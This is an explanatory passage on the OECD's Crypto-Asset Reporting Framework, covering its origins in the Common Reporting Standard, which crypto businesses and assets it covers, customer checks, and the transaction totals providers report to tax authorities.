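# The Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework: extending automatic tax information exchange to crypto service providers

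## Why bank reporting did not cover crypto-assets

The Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF) is an international standard under which crypto exchanges, brokers and similar businesses report their customers' transactions to a tax authority every year. That authority passes the data to the country where each customer is resident for tax. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, published the rules in October 2022 in its *Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework and Amendments to the Common Reporting Standard* (2022). The OECD has no power over crypto exchanges, so countries and territories have to write the rules into their own law. By December 2025, 75 had committed to doing so, with the first exchanges of data due in 2027, according to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi* (2025).

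Most of the framework's machinery comes from an older system that governments built for banks.

### How automatic exchange works

Many countries tax their residents on worldwide income, but a tax authority generally cannot demand records from a bank abroad. It can ask the foreign tax authority about a particular taxpayer, and such requests are still common, but they only help if it already has some reason to ask. Under automatic exchange, one tax authority regularly sends taxpayer data to another, usually every year, without a specific request.

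For bank accounts and similar holdings, the rules are those of the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), which the OECD adopted in 2014. Suppose a woman who lives in Portugal opens an investment account with a bank in Singapore. The data then moves in four steps:

1. The customer gives the bank a signed statement of who she is and where she is resident for tax. The bank checks it against the identity documents that it collects under anti-money-laundering law.
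2. After the end of the year the bank reports the account to Singapore's tax authority, with her name, address and taxpayer number, the balance and the income.
3. Singapore's tax authority sorts the reports it has received by country and sends the Portuguese ones to Portugal.
4. Portugal's tax authority compares the report with her tax return. If she left the account out, it now has grounds to ask why.

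The standard covers most bank deposits, financial assets held in custody, life insurance contracts and financial investments, and in certain cases accounts held by companies or other entities that the taxpayer controls. The OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025) reports that 116 jurisdictions have begun exchanging information, and that the 2024 exchanges covered over 171 million accounts worth nearly €13 trillion.

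The system depends on the bank in the second step. The bank knows who the customer is, because the law requires it to check her identity, and how much money is in her account, because it keeps the records. A tax authority needs both facts to know whom to assess and for how much. The bank is also easy to regulate, because it has a licence that can be revoked and an office that inspectors can visit. Unlike its customer, it does not owe the tax. Where no such intermediary exists, the first report has to come from the taxpayer, who has a reason to leave things out.

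### Crypto-assets and the businesses that handle them

A crypto-asset is a digital token that exists as an entry on a distributed ledger, usually a blockchain. Many computers keep matching copies of this database, and cryptography protects it against tampering. Bitcoin is the best-known crypto-asset. Others include stablecoins, whose issuers aim to hold their value steady against something like the US dollar, and non-fungible tokens, each of which is unique and often represents a digital picture or collectible. The holder controls a token through a private key, a long secret number that authorises transfers. Anyone who has the key can send the token to anyone else in the world without a bank's approval.

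Many people nevertheless use a crypto exchange, a company that lets customers buy and sell crypto-assets for official currency or swap one kind for another. Exchanges often keep their customers' keys as well, which is called custody. The customer then sees a balance on the exchange's books, much as a bank customer does.

Users of a private wallet hold the keys themselves, so no provider has custody. The OECD distinguishes "hot" wallets, which are online, from "cold" wallets, which are offline, and regards both as relevant to tax authorities. For reporting purposes, though, who holds the keys matters more than whether the wallet is online, because an online private wallet is no more visible to a bank than an offline one.

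Decentralised platforms offer trading or lending largely through software on a blockchain. A user connects a private wallet, and the software carries out the transaction according to fixed rules. Often no company holds the assets or asks for the user's name.

Crypto businesses were still subject to some regulation. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, has a category for them called virtual asset service providers. Broadly, these are people or companies that carry out activities for customers as a business, such as exchanging virtual assets for official currency or for one another. Under the FATF's *Updated Guidance for a Risk-Based Approach to Virtual Assets* (2021), countries should license or register these providers and supervise them, and the relevant rules for financial institutions also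 apply to them. What a business calls itself does not affect whether it falls into the category. Firms that only supply ancillary products or services to a virtual asset network are excluded, according to the FATF's *Guidance for a Risk-Based Approach for Virtual Assets* (2021), a short companion to the full text.

Anti-money-laundering rules require a provider to identify its customers and report suspicious transactions to the authorities, but not to send a yearly statement for the tax authority in each customer's own country. A customer who sells bitcoin at a profit and doesn't declare the gain may not look suspicious to the provider. The FATF's category was still useful to the OECD because it covered businesses that already had to identify their customers, at least in countries that apply the FATF's rules.

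On many blockchains every transfer is public, but the ledger records addresses, which are strings of characters, rather than names or countries of tax residence, so tax authorities could not rely on it alone in place of information from businesses. The FATF accepted in 2021 that public ledgers can help investigators, especially in combination with other information, but described how hard they are to interpret. Seven blockchain analytics companies had supplied data on transfers that involve no regulated business, such as those between two private wallets, and their figures differed so much that the FATF found no consensus on the size of this part of the market. Such transfers fall largely outside the FATF's standards, which place duties on intermediaries and only exceptionally on individuals. The FATF had seen no distinct shift towards these transfers by 2021, but warned that one could come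 as more countries regulated the providers.

### Two gaps in the Common Reporting Standard

The OECD's *International Standards for Automatic Exchange of Information in Tax Matters* (2023), the complete version of the framework, describes two separate problems.

One reason was that the CRS applies to official currency and to traditional financial assets, such as shares and bonds, held in accounts with financial institutions. Most crypto-assets are neither. A bank that held bitcoin for a foreign customer would therefore have to report the customer's deposits and shares, but usually not the bitcoin.

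The other reason concerned the businesses. Only a "financial institution" has to report under the CRS, and the term covers only four types of business. JD Supra's *Amendments to the Common Reporting Standard*, which describes the version in force in the Cayman Islands, lists them: depository institutions, custodial institutions, specified insurance companies and investment entities. A crypto exchange may be none of these, in which case it has nothing to report under the CRS, even if some of the tokens it handles count as financial assets. The OECD gives the example of company shares issued as crypto tokens, which can fall under both the CRS and the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework.

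| What the customer holds | Does the asset count under the CRS? | Does a financial institution hold it? | Report under the original CRS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares at a bank | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bitcoin at a bank | Usually not | Yes | Usually not |
| Shares in token form at a crypto exchange outside the CRS definition | Yes | No | No |
| Bitcoin at the same exchange | Usually not | No | No |
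| Bitcoin in a private wallet | Usually not | No institution involved | No |

The problem in the last row differs from the others because a private wallet involves no institution, so widening the definition of "financial institution" would not bring it into reporting. The OECD cites private wallets, along with exchanges, as a reason tax authorities did not reliably receive information about crypto-assets. The framework addresses holdings in private wallets indirectly, by having providers report customers' transfers to them.

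The two gaps were connected. The CRS defines a custodial institution as one that holds financial assets for others as a substantial part of its business, so if bitcoin is not a financial asset, a company that holds only bitcoin for its customers is not a custodial institution. The OECD could perhaps have brought in many exchanges just by adding crypto-assets to the list of financial assets. But a test based on custody is poorly suited to some businesses, such as certain brokers and operators of crypto cash machines, that can carry out a trade without holding the customer's assets afterwards. Account balances also show little of the activity of customers who trade all year and then withdraw everything to a private wallet in December.

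The OECD instead wrote a separate framework for businesses that carry out crypto-asset exchanges for customers, reasoning that these businesses have the best view of what was traded and at what value. It also amended the CRS to include products closer to ordinary banking. The OECD's *Consolidated text of the Common Reporting Standard (2025)* (2025) adds certain electronic money products and central bank digital currencies, which are digital forms of official money. It also covers indirect investment in crypto-assets through derivatives and investment vehicles. Buying bitcoin on an exchange would thus come under the framework, while buying into a fund that holds bitcoin would come under the amended CRS.

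The gaps in the CRS's legal definitions are plain from its text, but how much tax was lost through them is less clear. The OECD argued that crypto-assets would gradually erode the gains that the CRS had brought. *Bringing Tax Transparency to Crypto-Assets* (OECD, 2024) explains that if tax authorities can see bank accounts but not crypto-assets, some taxpayers will move their money, and the crypto sector will gain a competitive advantage over banks unrelated to the quality of its services. This is plausible and follows from how the CRS works. But the introduction to the 2023 standards does not estimate how much wealth had already moved for this reason or how much tax had gone unpaid, so the size of the loss was a matter of inference at this stage.

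### From the G20 to a finished standard

The OECD says it developed the framework under a mandate from the G20, the group of large economies. The earliest G20 text usually cited is a communiqué of 7 April 2021, which Digital Policy Alert's *OECD Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF) for global tax transparency* lists as a request to the OECD. In the communiqué, the finance ministers supported the OECD's "ongoing work to explore proposals" for automatic exchange on crypto-assets. This wording is milder than a mandate or a request, and it means the work had already begun. Around the same time, the OECD was reviewing the CRS and identified crypto-assets as a key risk to the standard's effectiveness.

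The OECD sought public comment on a draft framework from 22 March to 29 April 2022. Its announcement, *Tax transparency framework for crypto-assets and amendments to the Common Reporting Standard* (2022), still referred to the "possible adoption" of a framework. The draft, *Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework and Amendments to the Common Reporting Standard* (2022), has the same title as the final rules. Some of the OECD's questions were basic, such as whether the draft covered the right assets and businesses, whether some providers might have no link to any country that could require them to report, and how to value a token that rarely trades.

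The draft rules would have let a tax authority opt to receive a list of the outside wallet addresses to which each customer had sent assets. The finished rules instead require a provider to report the total number of units and total value of transfers to addresses that it does not know to belong to another virtual asset service provider or a financial institution. A tax authority that finds the totals worrying can then request the addresses through the older channels. Tax authorities therefore routinely receive less detail than they could have under the draft, and for private wallets they again rely partly on the specific requests that automatic exchange was meant to reduce.

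The OECD's Committee on Fiscal Affairs approved the framework on 26 August 2022, and the OECD published it on 10 October. Countries could write the reporting rules into their laws, but the OECD still had to produce the agreement under which tax authorities would exchange the data, the common file format, and fuller requirements for enforcement. In November 2022, the G20 leaders welcomed the framework in Bali and called on the OECD to finish this work. They also invited the Global Forum, a body of over 170 members that monitors whether countries carry out the tax transparency standards, to ensure that the relevant jurisdictions put the framework into practice.

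The OECD published the exchange agreement with the complete standards in June 2023. The agreement is based on Article 6 of the Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters, a treaty that allows its parties to exchange tax information automatically. Countries can use bilateral agreements instead. On 8 June 2023, the OECD's Council revised its recommendation on automatic exchange to cover the framework as well as the CRS.

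The file format, an XML schema, followed separately. It fixes which piece of data goes in which field, so that one authority's computers can read another's files. Tax authorities use it with one another, and providers can use it to report to them where national law allows. The OECD was still issuing supporting documents two years later. Orbitax's *OECD Publishes Consolidated CRS Text and Tax Administration User Guides* records that in June 2025 the OECD issued a guide to the format's status messages, which a receiving authority can use to notify the sender of errors in a file.

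## Which businesses and assets are covered

The framework places its duties on "Reporting Crypto-Asset Service Providers", or reporting providers. Under the OECD's rules, these are individuals and entities whose business includes "effectuating Exchange Transactions for or on behalf of customers". They may do so as a counterparty, as an intermediary or by making a trading platform available. An exchange transaction is a swap between a relevant crypto-asset and official currency, or between relevant crypto-assets. Relevant crypto-assets are, roughly, those that people can use to pay or invest, apart from digital forms of official money and some regulated e-money.

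The definitions of covered businesses and covered assets depend on each other. A business that only swaps assets that are not relevant crypto-assets carries out no exchange transactions, so it is not a reporting provider.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

"Entity" includes companies, partnerships, trusts and foundations. The definition of a reporting provider also covers individuals, so a sole trader who buys and sells bitcoin for cash can qualify.

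A reporting provider has to offer its service "as a business". According to the OECD's commentary on the rules, this excludes people who provide a service very infrequently and for non-commercial reasons. Someone who once sells a friend some bitcoin at cost is therefore not covered, but someone who does so every weekend without making a profit is harder to classify, since the exclusion refers to both frequency and motive. The commentary refers to each country's own rules on what a business is, so the answer could vary by country.

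"Effectuating" an exchange transaction means providing any service through which a customer can receive relevant crypto-assets for official currency, do the reverse, or swap one relevant crypto-asset for another. Some less obvious services meet this description. The OECD's *Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework* (2025), a list of answers to frequently asked questions, gives two examples:

- In "wrapping", a customer hands over a token and receives another that represents it, often on a different blockchain.
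- In "liquid staking", a customer locks up tokens to help validate transactions on a blockchain and receives a tradable token that stands for them.

Both are exchange transactions, even where they aren't taxable sales under tax law, so a company that offered nothing else would seem to be a reporting provider. A customer who puts up bitcoin as collateral for a loan, however, isn't paying for anything with it, so no exchange takes place. A business that only made such loans would apparently fall outside the definition, but a reporting provider that also makes loans has to report the crypto movements as transfers.

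The phrase "for or on behalf of customers" excludes validators and miners, who check other people's transactions and add them to the ledger in return for a reward. The OECD does not regard this work alone as a service to customers, even when it is paid. The phrase also excludes a company that trades bitcoin on someone else's exchange purely for its own profit, because the company is a customer of that exchange and has no customers of its own.

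The definition names three ways of carrying out exchanges for customers:

- A counterparty trades with the customer directly. The OECD's examples include dealers who sell from their own stock and exchanges that quote a buying and a selling price and keep the difference. A firm that buys new tokens from their issuer to resell to customers also counts, whereas an issuer that only creates and issues a token does not.
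- An intermediary stands between the customer and the other side of the trade. A broker who completes clients' orders is the standard case.
- A trading platform is any software that allows users to carry out exchanges, "either partially or in their entirety". Whoever has control or sufficient influence over it, enough to identify the users and report their trades, makes it available to them.

These are examples, not a complete list, because the rules introduce them with the word "including". The commentary confirms that a business can qualify in other ways if it functionally provides the same service, whatever technology it uses.

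### Why the OECD defined a function

The OECD describes the CRS's four types of financial institution partly by what they do, but two of the descriptions include income thresholds. A company is a custodial institution only if it earns at least 20% of its gross income, usually measured over three years, from holding financial assets for others and providing related services. The threshold for an investment entity's relevant activities is 50%.

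Unlike the CRS definition of a custodial institution, the framework's definition of a reporting provider has no minimum share of income. A supermarket chain that runs crypto cash machines in its shops and earns 0.1% of its income from them would be far below the CRS threshold, but under the framework it has to report the machines' customers just as a specialist exchange would. If the chain only rents floor space to another company that runs the machines, that company is the likely reporting provider.

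Defining covered businesses by whether they "effectuate" exchanges makes the reporting duty hard to escape by relabelling a business or placing it inside a larger one. However, it leaves companies less certain whether they are covered. A firm can look up whether it holds a banking licence, but it has to work out for itself whether it "effectuates" exchanges, and a small firm may need legal advice to do so.

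A functional definition can also apply to several businesses in one transaction. If a broker passes a client's order to a trading platform, both are reporting providers for it. The OECD lets them agree by contract that one will carry out the customer checks for both, but each remains responsible if the checks are inadequate.

### Testing the definition on different businesses

The commentary is explicit about most of the businesses below, but whether the custodian and the wallet maker are covered has to be inferred from the wording of the definition.

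| Business | Reporting provider? | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker who completes clients' crypto orders | Yes | Acts as an intermediary | Commentary |
| Operator of crypto cash machines | Yes | Customers swap crypto-assets for cash or other crypto-assets | Commentary |
| Custodian that offers no trading | Apparently not | Holds and moves assets but exchanges nothing | Inference |
| Wallet maker with a built-in swap button | Often | The app lets users carry out exchanges, but the maker also needs enough control | Inference |
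| Bulletin board that only displays prices | No | Users have to trade elsewhere | Commentary |
| Miner or validator that does nothing else | No | Does not carry out exchanges for customers | Commentary |
| Fund that invests in crypto-assets | No | Investors cannot swap crypto-assets through the fund | Commentary |

The OECD's definition of a reporting provider mentions exchange transactions but not transfers or safekeeping, which suggests that a company that only stores bitcoin and sends it where the customer directs is not covered. This omission is surprising, because holding assets for customers brings many institutions into the CRS. Mondaq's *The OECD Crypto Asset Reporting Framework DAC 8 Malta* lists custodial wallet providers among the businesses that report under both the framework and DAC8, the EU directive that puts it into EU law. However, the article does not distinguish custodians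 that offer trading, as many do, from those that don't.

The amended CRS does not obviously fill this gap, because it defines a custodial account as one that holds financial assets, and bitcoin itself is still not a financial asset. A customer could therefore keep bitcoin with a pure custodian for years without the custodian reporting it. The customer will usually have bought the bitcoin through a reporting provider and will need another one to sell it, which narrows the gap. But a tax authority may not learn from the custodian that the bitcoin is still there.

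A company that solely creates or sells software is not a reporting provider, so the maker of a wallet app that only stores keys and sends tokens is not covered. Adding a swap button lets users carry out at least part of an exchange, which is enough to make the app a trading platform under the OECD's definition. If the company passes orders to an exchange with which it has a contract, takes a fee and can switch the feature off, it will struggle to argue that it only sells software. If the button connects users to a decentralised platform that somebody else built and nobody clearly runs, whether the company is covered depends on how a country applies the test of control or sufficient influence.

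A business can be a reporting provider even if it does not hold its users' crypto-assets, so wallet makers are not exempt just because users hold their own keys. The OECD's *Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework and amended Common Reporting Standard* (2024), which introduced the first set of answers to frequently asked questions, confirmed this reading of the definition, which does not mention custody. The rule matters commercially because many services without custody have been built around not knowing their users.

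An online bulletin board that only displays offers to buy and sell bitcoin is not covered by the framework. If its owner adds a feature that matches two users and completes the trade, it becomes a trading platform and is covered, even if the owner never holds the bitcoin or the money.

### Which crypto-assets count

The rules define a crypto-asset as a representation of value that people can trade or transfer digitally and that relies on a cryptographically secured distributed ledger, or similar technology, to validate and secure transactions. A blockchain record that tracks a shipment of coffee or registers land is not a crypto-asset if the record does not itself convey ownership of the coffee or land.

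The technological requirement applies to the asset rather than to each trade. A bitcoin trade between two customers of the same exchange therefore counts even if the exchange only updates its own books and records nothing on the blockchain. The phrase "similar technology" allows the definition to cover later inventions that also let people validate transactions without a central intermediary.

The definition of a crypto-asset includes bitcoin, stablecoins, non-fungible tokens, and tokenised shares and derivatives. One of the OECD's examples is a token designed to move three times as much as the price of another crypto-asset. The underlying price rises by 10%, and the holder redeems the token for stablecoins at a 30% gain. The framework treats this redemption as an exchange of one crypto-asset for another.

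From this broad group the rules subtract three kinds of asset, and what remains are the relevant crypto-assets:

- Central bank digital currencies, because they are official money in digital form.
- "Specified electronic money products", which represent a single official currency and which the holder has a regulatory right to redeem at face value.
- Crypto-assets that a provider "has adequately determined" to be unusable for payment or investment.

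The provider must determine whether the last exclusion applies. It can start from its anti-money-laundering classification, since an asset that counts as a virtual asset under the FATF's standards is always a relevant crypto-asset. It must assess any other asset individually and treat it as relevant if in doubt. Tokenized airline miles or restaurant vouchers would generally be excluded if customers can spend them only within a fixed network and cannot sell them at a market price.

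### Stablecoins

Whether a stablecoin is a relevant crypto-asset depends mostly on the holder's legal rights. To count as specified electronic money, it has to meet five conditions:

1. It represents a single official currency.
2. The issuer creates it in return for funds, for the purpose of making payments.
3. It gives the holder a claim on the issuer in the same currency.
4. Someone other than the issuer accepts it as payment.
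5. Regulation obliges the issuer to redeem it at face value in that currency whenever the holder asks.

A dollar stablecoin can therefore meet the conditions if the law requires its issuer to give any holder a dollar for it. If the issuer only promises redemption in its own terms, the stablecoin fails the last condition, however reliably the issuer has paid in the past. A stablecoin that tracks a basket of currencies fails the first condition.

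The OECD was reviewing the condition on redemption in 2025 because it had caused uncertainty, according to the industry body Global Digital Finance in *CARF and CRS 2.0 Survival Skills for the Run Up to 2026* (2025). In December the OECD allowed procedural limits on redemption but not substantive ones. An issuer may charge a reasonable fee, check for illegal activity or redeem only during business hours. It may not restrict the right itself, which must apply to every token in the issuance. An issuer that redeemed only for large institutional clients would presumably fail the condition. Providers may rely on a regulator's authorisation of the product instead of analysing the law themselves.

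A new law can change a stablecoin's status partway through a year. Providers report the stablecoin as a relevant crypto-asset until it meets all the conditions. From then on they treat it as official currency, so a customer who swaps bitcoin for it has sold bitcoin for money. For simplicity, countries may let providers use either treatment for all or part of that year.

The exclusion means that tax authorities miss some transfers. A provider reports a transfer when a customer sends bitcoin to a private wallet, but not when the customer sends a stablecoin that counts as e-money, because the framework's definition of a transfer covers only relevant crypto-assets. Once the stablecoin is in the private wallet, it is not reported under the CRS either, because no institution holds it for the customer. This matters little for capital gains, since a stablecoin is meant to keep its value and the provider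 will already have reported the sale of any bitcoin used to buy it. It matters more if someone receives undeclared wages or business income in stablecoins.

The definition of specified electronic money leaves out products that exist only to forward a customer's money, such as a migrant worker's payment to relatives, unless the business ordinarily holds the funds for more than 60 days. Under the CRS, this exception spares low-risk products from reporting. Under the framework, read literally, it has the opposite effect, because a remittance token on a blockchain does not qualify for the e-money exclusion and remains a relevant crypto-asset.

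### Collectible tokens

The OECD's commentary gives little weight to the fact that sellers often market non-fungible tokens as collectibles. It treats a token that people trade on a marketplace as usable for payment or investment. Taken literally, this would bring a digital football card worth two dollars under the framework once its owner listed it for sale.

The later answers from the OECD are more lenient. A provider can exclude a non-fungible token if all of the following are true:

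- It does not represent a financial asset or a fungible crypto-asset, meaning one whose units are interchangeable.
- Nobody markets it as an investment, and it is not subject to financial regulation.
- It is not a virtual asset under the FATF's standards.
- As far as the provider reasonably knows when it reports, the token has a low value and no meaningful trading volume. The OECD's example of a low value is a token that has never traded above USD 200.

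Suppose three football cards meet every condition for exclusion except perhaps the last. One has changed hands twice, for at most USD 40, so the provider can probably leave it out. Another has sold once for USD 250, which is above the OECD's example limit. A third has never sold for more than USD 50 but belongs to a series with thousands of sales a week, so its trading volume may be too high for exclusion. Countries can set their own value and volume limits in law, so the same card could be covered in one country but not in another.

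Whether a marketplace is a reporting provider can also depend on these limits. One that sells only cheap, rarely traded cards has no exchange transactions to report. If some of its cards become valuable, it may have to start identifying the customers who trade them, so it needs to watch prices.

### How the framework and the amended CRS divide the work

The OECD also amended the CRS because some new products are more like bank accounts or ordinary investments than crypto-assets. Financial institutions were often already reporting on the customers who held these products, so amending the CRS was simpler than creating a second set of duties.

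E-money and central bank digital currencies are reported under the amended CRS rather than the CARF. Customers can use them in place of a bank account, and the OECD wanted them to face the same reporting as bank deposits. A tax authority also learns more about such an account from its year-end balance than from a list of swaps. The amended CRS treats businesses that hold these products for customers as depository institutions, like banks. All of a customer's e-money products at one institution count as one account, which the institution does not have to report if its rolling 90-day average balance never exceeds USD 10,000 during the year. Central banks are usually exempt, but they have to report if they hold digital currency for ordinary people and businesses.

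Funds needed a smaller change. An investor in a bitcoin fund owns a share of the fund, not the bitcoin, and the CRS already covered interests in funds. But its definition of an investment entity counted only investment in financial assets and money. The OECD added relevant crypto-assets, so a fund that holds only bitcoin can now qualify as an investment entity.

The OECD extended the definition of a financial asset to include any interest in a relevant crypto-asset, including derivatives such as futures and options. A broker can therefore report a client's bitcoin futures in the same way as gold futures. If the seller delivers actual bitcoin through a reporting provider, the delivery is an exchange transaction under the framework.

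| Product | Framework | Amended CRS |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin bought on an exchange | Yes | No |
| Central bank digital currency held for a customer | No | Yes |
| Stablecoin that counts as e-money | No, treated as official currency | Yes, if an institution holds it and the balance is large enough |
| Ordinary bitcoin future in a custodial account | Only if settled by delivering bitcoin | Yes |
| Ordinary share in a fund that holds bitcoin | No | Yes |
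| Derivative in token form | Yes | Yes, in a custodial account |
| Share token that holders can move to a private wallet | Yes | Yes, in a custodial account |
| Share token that only custodians can hold | No | Yes |

Short summaries tend to obscure these distinctions. Global Digital Finance places tokenised securities and crypto derivatives under the amended CRS but doesn't mention that the framework can also apply to them. SIF, the Swiss government's secretariat for international finance, says the new definition of a financial asset includes "certain crypto assets". The definition does include tokenised shares, but it covers only interests in bitcoin, such as futures, and not bitcoin itself.

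### Avoiding double reporting

To reduce overlap between the framework and the CRS, the OECD excluded e-money and central bank currencies from the framework, which prevents most duplication for those products. The amended CRS definition of an investment entity also disregards the service of carrying out exchange transactions for customers, so running a crypto exchange does not by itself make a company an investment entity. A business subject to both standards can reuse the customer checks it has already made for new accounts under the CRS.

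Some assets, such as company shares in token form, are still covered by both the framework and the CRS. The OECD shows how to limit duplicate reporting with the example of a crypto exchange that is also a financial institution. A customer starts the year with five units of a security token in a custodial account there, buys three more, sells two, and ends the year with six. The exchange reports the account balance under the CRS and the purchases and sales under the framework. It can then leave the sale proceeds out of its CRS report.

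This rule is optional and removes only the duplicate figure for sale proceeds. The exchange still sends two reports about the same customer and tokens, each under a different set of rules.

Financial firms also objected that applying the framework to tokenised assets already reported under the CRS would add work without revealing hidden assets. For example, a bank may record a bond on a blockchain to speed up settlement but still hold it for clients in ordinary custody accounts. The clients cannot send the bond to a private wallet, and the bank already reports their accounts under the CRS. Industry participants urged the OECD to exclude tokenised assets, according to TaxProf Blog's *OECD Tokenized Assets Can Fall Outside Crypto Reporting* (2025).

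Under OECD guidance, a tokenised financial asset is not a crypto-asset if, for regulatory or other legal reasons, people can hold and transfer it only through custodial accounts at depository or custodial institutions. The same applies to an interest in a regulated fund if the law allows only the fund or its agent to register and transfer it. Bloomberg Government's *Tokenized Assets Can Fall Outside Crypto Reporting, OECD Says* (2025) covered the new guidance on 18 December 2025, two weeks before exchanges in the first participating countries had to begin collecting data.

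The OECD based this on the original definition's purpose of covering assets that people can hold and transfer without traditional intermediaries. It did not exempt all tokenised assets. A share token that its owner can legally move to a private wallet still falls under both standards, because the custodian cannot see who trades it after it is withdrawn.

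## What is reported about each customer

A reporting provider has to find out where every customer is resident for tax. It reports only on customers resident in countries that have an agreement to receive the data, and on certain people who control companies or trusts.

Suppose that a woman who lives in Japan opens an account with a crypto exchange in the UK, and that the two countries exchange data under the framework. The exchange then has to do the following:

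1. When she opens the account, it obtains a self-certification, which is her signed or affirmed statement of who she is and where she is resident for tax.
2. It checks the statement against what it knows about her, including her identity documents.
3. During the year it records her trades and transfers, and looks out for signs that she has moved to another country.
4. After the end of the year it adds up her transactions in each crypto-asset.
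5. It files the totals with a tax authority, here the UK's, which sends them to Japan. Each country sets its own filing date, early enough to pass the data on in time.
6. It keeps its records for at least five years after the filing deadline, so records for 2026 have to last until 2032. The records have to remain available even if the exchange goes out of business.

These steps resemble those that banks follow under the CRS, except that a crypto provider reports the year's transactions instead of a year-end balance.

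### Establishing where a customer lives

Under the OECD's rules, an individual's self-certification must include her name, home address, date of birth, every country where she is resident for tax, and her taxpayer number for each country that will receive a report. The exchange may fill in the form from its own records, except for her tax residence, which she has to state herself. It can also reuse a statement she gave for another tax purpose if it is complete. Even a single transaction can create a customer relationship, so someone who uses a crypto cash machine once may have to complete a self-certification.

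The taxpayer number helps Japan's tax authority match the report to the right person. Some countries don't issue such numbers, and a few, such as Australia, don't require taxpayers to provide them. A country can also offer an online service where customers can prove their identity directly to their own government. The exchange then receives a reference code and reports it instead of the number.

The exchange can accept a self-certification unless it knows, or has reason to know, that some of the information is wrong. It has reason to know if a reasonably prudent person in its position would question the self-certification. The exchange doesn't have to analyse Japanese tax law.

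If the customer claims to be resident in Singapore but her identity documents show an address in Osaka, the exchange cannot rely on her self-certification. It needs a corrected statement or a reasonable explanation, with documents where appropriate, before it trades for her. In the OECD's example, a diplomat who lives in one country but remains resident for tax in another shows her diplomatic passport. Foreign students and people who commute across a border may also have reasonable explanations.

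This check finds contradictions, but a false statement that matches the documents will pass. A customer with a genuine document from Singapore might now live in Japan for most of the year. If nothing in the exchange's files reveals this, her data will go to the wrong country.

### Existing customers and customers who move

Providers have 12 months after the rules take effect to obtain and check self-certifications from existing customers. Where the rules took effect on 1 January 2026, they have until about the end of 2026. Existing customers may be harder to persuade than new ones because they already have their accounts.

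The OECD's draft would have required providers to refuse all reportable transactions for any customer without a valid self-certification, including existing customers who missed the deadline. The October 2022 rules left out this explicit ban and instead required each country to have rules and procedures that ensure compliance.

The draft would also have made customers confirm their details at least every 36 months. The OECD dropped this requirement, so a self-certification now remains valid until the exchange knows or has reason to know that circumstances have changed. The exchange should tell customers that they must report such changes, but it has no general duty to keep asking.

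Suppose the customer changes the address in her profile from Osaka to Lisbon. The exchange can keep treating her as resident only in Japan for up to 90 days while it seeks an explanation or a new self-certification. If it gets neither, it must treat her as resident in both Japan and Portugal. One of the two countries may receive data about someone it cannot tax, but she cannot avoid a report to Portugal by ignoring the exchange's messages.

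### Companies, trusts and the people who control them

A person could try to avoid being reported by trading through a company. The framework therefore requires providers to identify the people who control some of the companies, trusts and other entities that use their services.

Providers don't have to report on companies listed on a stock exchange, their related companies, government bodies, international organisations, central banks or most financial institutions. They report on other entities resident in a participating country, but they don't need to identify the people who control an "Active Entity". A company usually qualifies as one if less than half of its income is passive, such as dividends and rent, and less than half of its assets produce or are held to produce such income. Gains on crypto-assets generally count as passive, although the details depend on each country's rules.

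A Japanese bakery that earns nearly all its money from bread but owns a little bitcoin is an Active Entity. The exchange reports the bakery but not its owner. A company in the British Virgin Islands that owns only bitcoin is not an Active Entity, so the exchange has to find out who controls it.

An exchange identifies a company's controlling persons with the same test used under anti-money-laundering rules, which is often whether someone owns more than a set share of the company, such as 25%. If a woman in Japan owns 60% of a company and a man in France owns 40%, both normally count as controlling persons. The exchange prepares one report for Japan that names the woman and another for France that names the man.

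Each report contains the company's full transactions. The OECD's *Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework XML Schema* (2025), a guide to the file format, has a code for how someone controls a company but no field for the size of their stake. Japan would learn that the woman controls the company through ownership but would have to ask how much of it she owns.

If nobody owns enough of the company, the exchange looks for someone who controls it by other means, and if there is no one, it names a senior manager. A reported person may therefore have no share in the company's profits. For a trust, the controlling persons always include whoever set it up, the trustees, the beneficiaries and any protector (a person with powers to oversee the trustees), whether or not they exercise control.

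### What the provider adds up

For each type of crypto-asset, the provider reports a customer's transactions as totals in the categories below, not as individual trades. If a customer buys bitcoin 400 times, the report gives the total she paid, the number of units she bought and the number of purchases.

| Category | Value reported | Units | Number of transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases for official currency | Amount paid | Yes | Yes |
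| Sales for official currency | Amount received | Yes | Yes |
| Acquisitions in exchange for another crypto-asset | Market value | Yes | Yes |
| Disposals in exchange for another crypto-asset | Market value | Yes | Yes |
| Retail payments above USD 50,000 each | Market value | Yes | Yes |
| Other transfers in, by type where known | Market value | Yes | Yes |
| Other transfers out, by type where known | Market value | Yes | Yes |
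| Transfers to addresses that the provider does not know to belong to a virtual asset service provider or financial institution | Market value | Yes | No |

All values are net of transaction fees. A swap of one crypto-asset for another produces two entries, a disposal of the old asset and an acquisition of the new one. Since no money changes hands, the provider must determine what the assets were worth in official currency at the time. If a newly launched token has no market price, the provider can give it the same value as the asset the customer exchanged for it.

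A transfer has no second asset to compare, so the provider uses prices from its own trading platform if it has them. Otherwise the OECD sets an order of alternatives:

1. the value in the provider's own accounts
2. a price from a reliable company or website that collects market prices
3. the provider's most recent valuation
4. a reasonable estimate

The provider has to mark in the file which valuation method it used. The tax authority can then treat an estimate with more caution than a market price.

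Providers add together units of a fungible asset such as bitcoin, but they treat each non-fungible token with its own value as a separate type of asset. The OECD asks providers to name each asset by its Digital Token Identifier, a code from a public register, if it has one. This helps a tax authority recognise the same asset in reports from different providers.

#### Transfers

Providers also label transfers by type. The OECD's codes for incoming transfers include staking income, mining income, loans and airdrops (tokens distributed to many holders at once). The labels matter because staking income may be taxable when it arrives, while coins that a customer moves between her own accounts usually aren't income. If the provider doesn't know the reason for a transfer, it selects "unknown".

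Some sales will appear as transfers because the provider sees only one side of them. In an example from the OECD, a customer sends a token from an exchange to another person, who sends a different token directly to the customer's private wallet. Unless the exchange knows about the second token, it reports an outgoing transfer. It would also report a transfer if a customer sent bitcoin to someone for cash and the exchange didn't know about the payment.

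#### Retail payments

A person who spends bitcoin also disposes of it, and may make a taxable gain. The retail category is meant to show tax authorities the largest of these payments.

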